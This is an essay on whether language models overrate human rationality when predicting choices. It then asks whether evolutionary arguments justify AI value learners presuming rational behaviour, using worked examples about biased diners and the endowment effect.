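Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can predict people's choices without an explicit formula. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models available in 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They used 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10, and knew what share of human participants had picked each option.

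Liu and colleagues compared the answers with a simple standard of rationality, which is to take the gamble with the higher expected value. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this standard, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the standard and only 0.61 with what people really chose. More capable models generally predicted more rational choices. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning, its predictions matched neither the standard nor people's choices well. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys, it gave less rational answers that were closer to what people had chosen.

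Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 may arise because the step-by-step predictions were all-or-nothing, like the standard, while the human figures were shares of a group. Even so, a correlation of 0.61 means the models failed to predict a lot of human behaviour.

Liu and colleagues also tested reward inference by having each model compare 47 choices made by another person and judge how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others combined is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking people gave in an earlier experiment. People's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with a calculation that assumes noisy rationality. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation between GPT-4o's ranking and people's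 fell to 0.87.

People thus interpret one another's choices as if they were rational, though people often choose irrationally. GPT-4o interpreted choices in much the same way. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why language models can seem human to people while predicting their choices badly. But they did not ask people to predict others' choices between gambles, so they could not show whether the models overrated human rationality more than people do.

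### Tests on newer models

Developers have since replaced all five models, so Liu's figures are out of date for current models. So are those of a study that seems to support them, *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025). It had language models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction, such as half, of the average. If all the players reason perfectly and expect the others to do so too, they all choose 0. Real people choose much higher numbers. The table compares the average guesses of students in a 1995 experiment with those of four models told they were playing against such students. It also gives the guess that would have won against a group with the students' average.

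| | Half the average | Two thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| Winning guess | about 13 | about 24 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's announcement, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, adds that the models often lose by playing too cleverly. This is clearly true of Llama 4. But a good player should guess lower than the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right in the first game. GPT-4o guessed too high in that game, as if it had underrated the students. The models also adjusted to their opponents. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 5.4 on average against people who scored high on a test of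 reflective thinking and 21.0 against people who scored low.

Tests on models from 2026 found a different fault. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as predicting how people play economic games and answer personality questions. The general-purpose models predicted the average person's responses better than models trained specially on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people differ.

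Saxena and colleagues found the same narrowness. They described 1,000 real American households to language models and asked how each household would respond to an unexpected change in its future earnings. Only two of the models, Gemini Argon and GLM Flash, matched the spread of the households' real answers better than a guess that treated all seven possible answers as equally likely. In the job experiment, people moved gradually towards the standard job as the flexible one paid less, but the language models switched abruptly, as if β in the softened formula were very high.

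This resembles Liu's finding, but consistency does not imply rationality, because a model that always predicted the same foolish choice would be perfectly consistent. The models' own choices don't reliably show how they expect people to choose either. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), 12 models, including GPT-5.4, chose between standard and premium versions of products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the description presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical need. But a model can be easily swayed in its own choices and still predict that people will choose rationally, just as a person can.

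The evidence therefore shows that many current models make people look too much alike, but it is uncertain whether they still make people look too rational. Repeating Liu's gambles on these models would help settle that question, especially if people also predicted one another's choices and the models gave probabilities instead of single answers.

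## Whether evolution could justify treating human choices as rational

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine can't infer people's goals from their choices without some assumption about how they choose. The usual assumption is that people choose more or less rationally, and evolution might seem to justify it. Dennett thought that faith in natural selection would let us work out what creatures on a distant planet want, and a machine trying to understand humans is in a similar position.

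### How the argument would run

Hardly anyone seems to have made this argument in full, but the philosophers' case from selection and the engineers' need for an assumption fit together easily. A defender could put it like this:

1. A machine must assume something about how people choose before it can learn their goals from their choices.
2. Our ancestors differed in how well their choices served their needs, and those who chose badly left fewer descendants.
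3. Finding food, avoiding danger and keeping friends call for different choices at different times, so selection favoured a general ability to get what one wants. People now use that ability for goals that have little to do with reproduction.
4. A machine that knows nothing else about a person should therefore assume that the person's choices approximately serve the person's goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar idea, that researchers might learn something in advance about how people plan by treating many biases as the best use of limited thinking in an "ancestral" range of environments. They object that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The third step of the argument partly answers the second objection, since someone who inherited a talent for planning hunts can use it to plan a wedding.

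A defender could also appeal to everyday life. When a woman finds her shoes, catches her train and buys the coffee she wanted, a machine that assumed she chose well would be right each time. Replacing that assumption also looks laborious. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2020), Rohin Shah, who led the simulations of biased planners, called the assumption that people choose optimally "clearly false", but said that specifying all their biases would be hard too. Friedman (2001) similarly defends economists' use of the assumption, arguing that people are partly irrational but that, without a good theory of mistakes, only the rational part of their behaviour helps to predict it. This is a sensible reason, but it doesn't depend on evolution, and it would no longer hold if someone produced a good theory of mistakes.

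Writers who bring evolution into the study of human values mostly use it to guess what people want. Sarma and Hay argue in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) that an AI system that learns values by watching people must start from rough assumptions about them, and that better assumptions would let it learn from fewer examples and do less harm while learning. They suggest starting from the drives that humans share with other mammals. A later paper, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), lists these as play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that knows the family's pet is nutritious but doesn't realise that the family loves it. If the robot expected mammals to form attachments, it might be less likely to cook the pet. But a list of shared drives does not show that people are good at getting what they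 want.

The argument does need an assumption of this kind about goals. Selection would not have eliminated the ancestors of the man who hates cake and always does the opposite of what he wants, because a creature that longed to starve and always did the opposite would eat as well as any other and leave as many descendants. Selection acts on behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty is that very different minds can behave identically. Evolution helps to exclude such a man only if we already suppose that evolved creatures want food and safety, and don't merely tend to obtain them.

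### A guarantee of good choices

If selection guaranteed rational choice, a machine could treat whatever a person did as the best thing for that person. The laboratory errors count against this, and so does evolutionary theory, because selection can favour choices that are bad for the individual. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple case. Its model concerns copies of an AI agent, but it builds on an evolutionary model that Brennan and Lo published in 2011 and applies equally well to animals.

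Suppose that every year each animal in a population must choose between feeding in a valley and feeding on a hill. Only the valley has food in eight years out of ten, only the hill in the other two, and no animal can tell in advance. An animal that chooses correctly leaves three offspring, and one that chooses wrongly leaves none. Always going to the valley gives an animal an 80 per cent chance of eating. But a family line that always went there would die out the first time the valley failed. If each animal goes to the valley with a probability of 80 per cent, its chance of eating is only

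0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent,

yet over ten typical years its line grows about 400-fold, compared with 58-fold for a line that divides itself equally. Brennan and colleagues prove that matching the frequencies in this way gives the fastest long-run growth. As with the animals that gambled on food in a drought, the result depends on the whole line sharing the same fate. It also depends on a wrong choice being fatal to an animal's chances of reproducing, and the best division can change when these conditions do not hold.

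An observer who assumed that every choice was the best one for the chooser would conclude that an animal on the hill either liked hills or knew something its relatives in the valley didn't. In fact it has the same needs and information as they do. Selection can therefore make individuals choose differently, or make one person choose differently on different days, without any difference in what they want. The guarantee also fails when some errors do more harm than others, when the environment has changed, or when fitness conflicts with personal goals. A woman who panics every week at unreal dangers, or who can't resist cheap sweets, is a sufficient counterexample.

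### Likely to be right, but wrong in one direction

The more modest claim that selection makes good choices likely may well be true of most things people do in a day, but the softened rational-choice formula also assumes that mistakes are random slips. Recent work still relies on this assumption. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) models people either with the softened formula or as taking the best action except for an occasional random one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a standard model of random error, which gives practically the same results as the softened formula.

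Evolution should lead us to expect systematic errors rather than random ones. When one mistake was regularly worse than its opposite, selection favoured leaning towards the safer one. Brosnan and Jones (2023), in *Using an evolutionary approach to improve predictive ability in the social sciences*, make the general point that people's irrational behaviour is typically "directional, rather than random".

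Suppose a dish is worth 1 unit to a diner if it does her no harm, and illness would cost her 20. The true risk of illness is 2 per cent, so eating is worth

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58

on average, and she would do well to eat. She refuses, because an evolved caution about food makes her treat the risk as 10 per cent. By that reckoning, eating is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. Her caution is like that of the animal Stich imagined, which avoids every food resembling one that made it ill.

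Now suppose an observer knows the true risk and knows what the dish is worth to her. If the observer assumes that her beliefs are accurate and her choice rational, only a great dislike of illness can explain the refusal. Writing L for what illness costs her, refusing is rational only if

0.98 − 0.02 × L < 0,

which means that L is more than 49. The observer has more than doubled the true figure after watching one sensible woman turn down one meal.

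Watching her for longer does not help. Suppose she is offered a second dish, just as risky, that is worth 3 units to her. By her own estimate of the risk, its expected value is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7, so she eats it. The observer now concludes that L is below 147, which puts it between 49 and 147. This range is narrower than before, but it still excludes the true value of 20.

Allowing for random slips makes the problem worse. If the diner follows the softened formula with β at 2 but still treats the risk as 10 per cent, she will refuse the first dish about nine times in ten. A program that uses the same formula but assumes she knows the true risk will calculate that L is 104. If it then chose for her, it would give up as much as 2.1 units of her enjoyment to remove the risk from a meal, although removing it is worth only 0.42 to her.

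A program given the direction of her bias would estimate L better. Even without the size of the bias, it would not infer that L is above 49, because an exaggerated fear would explain her refusal equally well. If it were also told that she treats the risk as 10 per cent, it could infer from her refusal only that L is above 9, and from her acceptance that L is below 27. The softened formula, with the same correction, gives exactly 20.

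Even a small bias can lead the observer to a large error. If the diner had treated the risk as 3 per cent instead of 2, the smallest loss from illness consistent with her refusal would fall from 49 to about 32. The error is this large because a small probability multiplies a large loss, as it does in many choices where people want help, such as those about insurance, medicine and safety.

A good general record does not show that people choose well in the particular settings a machine observes. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which children choose between a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and get whichever tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. Reaching for what one wants is nearly always a good policy, and presumably was for our ancestors, but it fails here. A machine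 that assumed the children were choosing rationally would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Random slips would not explain why so many of them make the same mistake.

### Presuming rationality until something shows otherwise

The weakest version of the argument gives the machine only a starting presumption that human choices are rational. Bostrom and Sandberg use evolution to support a similar presumption in *The Wisdom of Nature*, where they suggest that anyone who wants to enhance human beings should first ask why we have not already evolved that way if the change would be an improvement. *Evolution heuristic* summarises three kinds of answer that would defeat this presumption against tampering: the environment may have changed, evolution's standard of success may differ from ours, or natural selection may have been unable to produce the improvement.

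The same three answers apply to choices. They don't undermine the presumption of rationality when a thirsty person reaches for water or steps back from a cliff, since thirst and cliffs have not changed and what is good for the person also helps pass on their genes. They weaken it for someone choosing a pension, because our ancestors had no pensions and comfort at 80 made little difference to how many children they had. The presumption is therefore weakest in many of the settings where engineers would like to use it, since machines that infer goals will often observe people shopping, borrowing and using their phones.

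Differences between people are a smaller problem here, because a machine could drop the presumption of rationality for one person on one subject and keep it for everyone else. A greater problem is that some errors do more harm than others. For choices about food, strangers or heights, evolution gives some reason to presume that people lean towards caution, so a machine that relied on evolution would not start by presuming that their beliefs are accurate.

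Any presumption also needs some way of being overturned. A court can overturn the presumption of innocence when it hears evidence of guilt, but a machine that only watches the diner will never find evidence that she chose badly, since a large enough dislike of illness can explain every refusal. It needs another source of evidence, such as what she says or how her values compare with one another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. If the diner happily travels to places where stomach upsets are common, that would be a reason to doubt that avoiding one night's illness is worth 49 good meals to her. The machine still couldn't tell whether she exaggerates the risk at home or underestimates it abroad.

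A better reason for letting people have what they choose is that the choice is theirs. A waiter can take away a dish that a diner refuses without thinking that she judged the risk correctly. A machine can likewise respect her refusal without concluding anything about how much she dreads illness. It needs to presume that she is rational only when it uses the refusal as evidence of what she would want in other situations, which is where errors in that presumption do the most harm.

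### Using evolution to predict mistakes

Evolutionary theory could instead help a machine predict where people go wrong and in which direction. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a LessWrong post, proposes that AI systems look to that field for a definition of human values, in the hope that it will also provide a "theory of errors". Friedman gave the lack of such a theory as his reason for assuming rationality.

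Brosnan and Jones have spent 20 years testing a proposal of this kind about the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more as soon as they own it. In a well-known experiment, students who chose between a mug and a chocolate bar split about evenly. When other students received one of the two and could swap it for the other, 90 per cent kept what they had.

In *Time-Shifted Rationality and the Law of Law's Leverage* (2001), Jones suggested that some choices that are irrational today would have made sense in an earlier period, and called this time-shifted rationality. Before laws and courts enforced bargains, anyone who handed something over might get nothing back. Suppose a man has a tool worth 10 units to him and could swap it for one worth 12, but one partner in four will run off with both. Trading is then worth 9 on average, so he should keep his tool. Someone with the same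 reluctance in a modern shop, where nobody runs off, will turn down good bargains. If he refused the same swap there, a machine that assumed his choices were rational would infer that he valued his own tool at more than 12.

Unlike many evolutionary explanations, this one led to new predictions. If the bias is old, other apes should have it, and it should be strongest for things that mattered most to survival. Brosnan, Jones and their colleagues gave chimpanzees, orangutans and gorillas one food and offered to exchange it for another. Many kept the food they had, even though they chose the other one when offered both. The effect was weaker or absent for toys. Chimpanzees held on to a tool for extracting food when the food was within reach, but readily traded it when the food was out of reach.

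The researchers then had one group of people score 24 items, ranging from free healthcare for life to a half-pound of styrofoam packing peanuts, for their relevance to survival and reproduction. Another group said how much they would pay for each item or accept for it. The scores predicted 52 per cent of the variation in the endowment effect. Jones says, in Vanderbilt Law School's *The Evolution Behind the Endowment Effect*, that the team would have been thrilled with 15 per cent. However, the prices were hypothetical, and the scores included factors such as an item's value, which might predict how firmly people hold on to it even if the bias did not evolve for the reason Jones gives. Still, a machine given these scores could predict roughly which items would have inflated selling prices, which the softened formula can't do.

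### What such predictions would require

Evidence from the Hadza of northern Tanzania, many of whom live by hunting and gathering, weakens the explanation. In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) found the endowment effect among Hadza with more exposure to markets and modern society but not among those in isolated areas. If selection produced the bias because our ancestors could not enforce trades, it ought to appear in people who live more as our ancestors did. Brosnan and Jones accept that culture influences the strength of the effect but say that this doesn't explain how it arose. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the isolated Hadza lack the effect. A machine that corrected the isolated Hadza's choices for this bias would introduce an error.

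Other proposed biases are also disputed, including the claim that men overestimate women's interest. The LessWrong post concedes that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible "just-so" hypotheses that are easier to invent than to test. Sarma and Hay's proposal about mammalian drives has the same weakness, and a follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), acknowledges "major controversies within these fields".

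Testing them would also take a great deal of biology. Stich warned Dennett that predicting what selection favours requires a detailed study of "the organism's physiology, its ecological environment and its history", and the same is true of predicting errors. To estimate how far the diner exaggerates the risk, a researcher would need to know how often food poisoned our ancestors, how much they lost by refusing it, and whether their caution affected what they believed or only what they ate. Nobody has good figures for these, so evolutionary theory could not have supplied the 10 per cent in the example.

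Evidence that a bias exists doesn't reveal how strongly it affects a particular person. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about anchoring, which seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Suppose a second diner has a weak heart, so that illness has a value of −60 for her. She knows that the risk is 2 per cent and rightly refuses the dish, because its expected value, 0.98 − 1.2, is negative. A machine that assumed she shared the usual exaggerated fear would underestimate how bad illness would be for her and might order the dish.

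Nobody can identify a mistake without some view of what the person wants, which also makes it hard to judge whether a choice is rational. Brosnan and Jones describe a woman who would pay at most $500 for a watch, buys it for $450, and then refuses $750 for it. Evolutionary theory may explain the gap between the two prices, but it does not show which price is the error. She may have undervalued the watch before she owned it, or she may overvalue it now. A machine deciding whether to insure it for her has to choose which valuation to use.

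People might settle such questions for themselves, but their judgements of what is rational are not stable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one answer. Judgements also vary between cultures, and the order of questions can affect what people say they value.

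Evolution does not determine which desires should count. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests inferring the motives built into human brains and giving AI systems the useful ones while leaving out others, such as aggression, but someone has to choose which to leave out. The LessWrong post raises the same question about people who eat themselves to death on sugar and fat, and concludes that evolutionary psychology doesn't answer it. It proposes asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. When a commenter objected that human values conflict, the author replied that his definition covers only what the great majority share. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that go further and use the evolutionary origins of our values as a reason to doubt them.

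Evolutionary theory may therefore be more useful for suggesting which errors to look for than for correcting them. A researcher who suspects that people exaggerate the dangers of food can test this without knowing anything about the Stone Age. She could tell the diner that two in every hundred people who order the dish fall ill, and see whether the diner changes her mind. If the diner orders it, she had probably overestimated the risk. If she still refuses, she may dread illness more than most people do, or the dish may disgust her, in which case it was never worth 1 unit to her that evening.
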